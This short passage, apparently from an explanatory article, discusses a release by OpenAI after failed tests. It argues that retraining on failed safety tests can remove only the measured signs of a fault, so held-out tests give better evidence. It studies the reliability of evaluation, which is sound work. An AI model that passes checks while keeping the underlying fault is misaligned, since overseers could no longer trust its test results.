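That release doesn't show whether the alarm was false. OpenAI may have corrected a real fault, or the newer model may never have had it. If developers used the failed tests to guide further training, passing them afterwards would be weaker evidence than passing them the first time, because the training could have removed only the signs that the tests measure. Passing new tests not used in the training would be better evidence.
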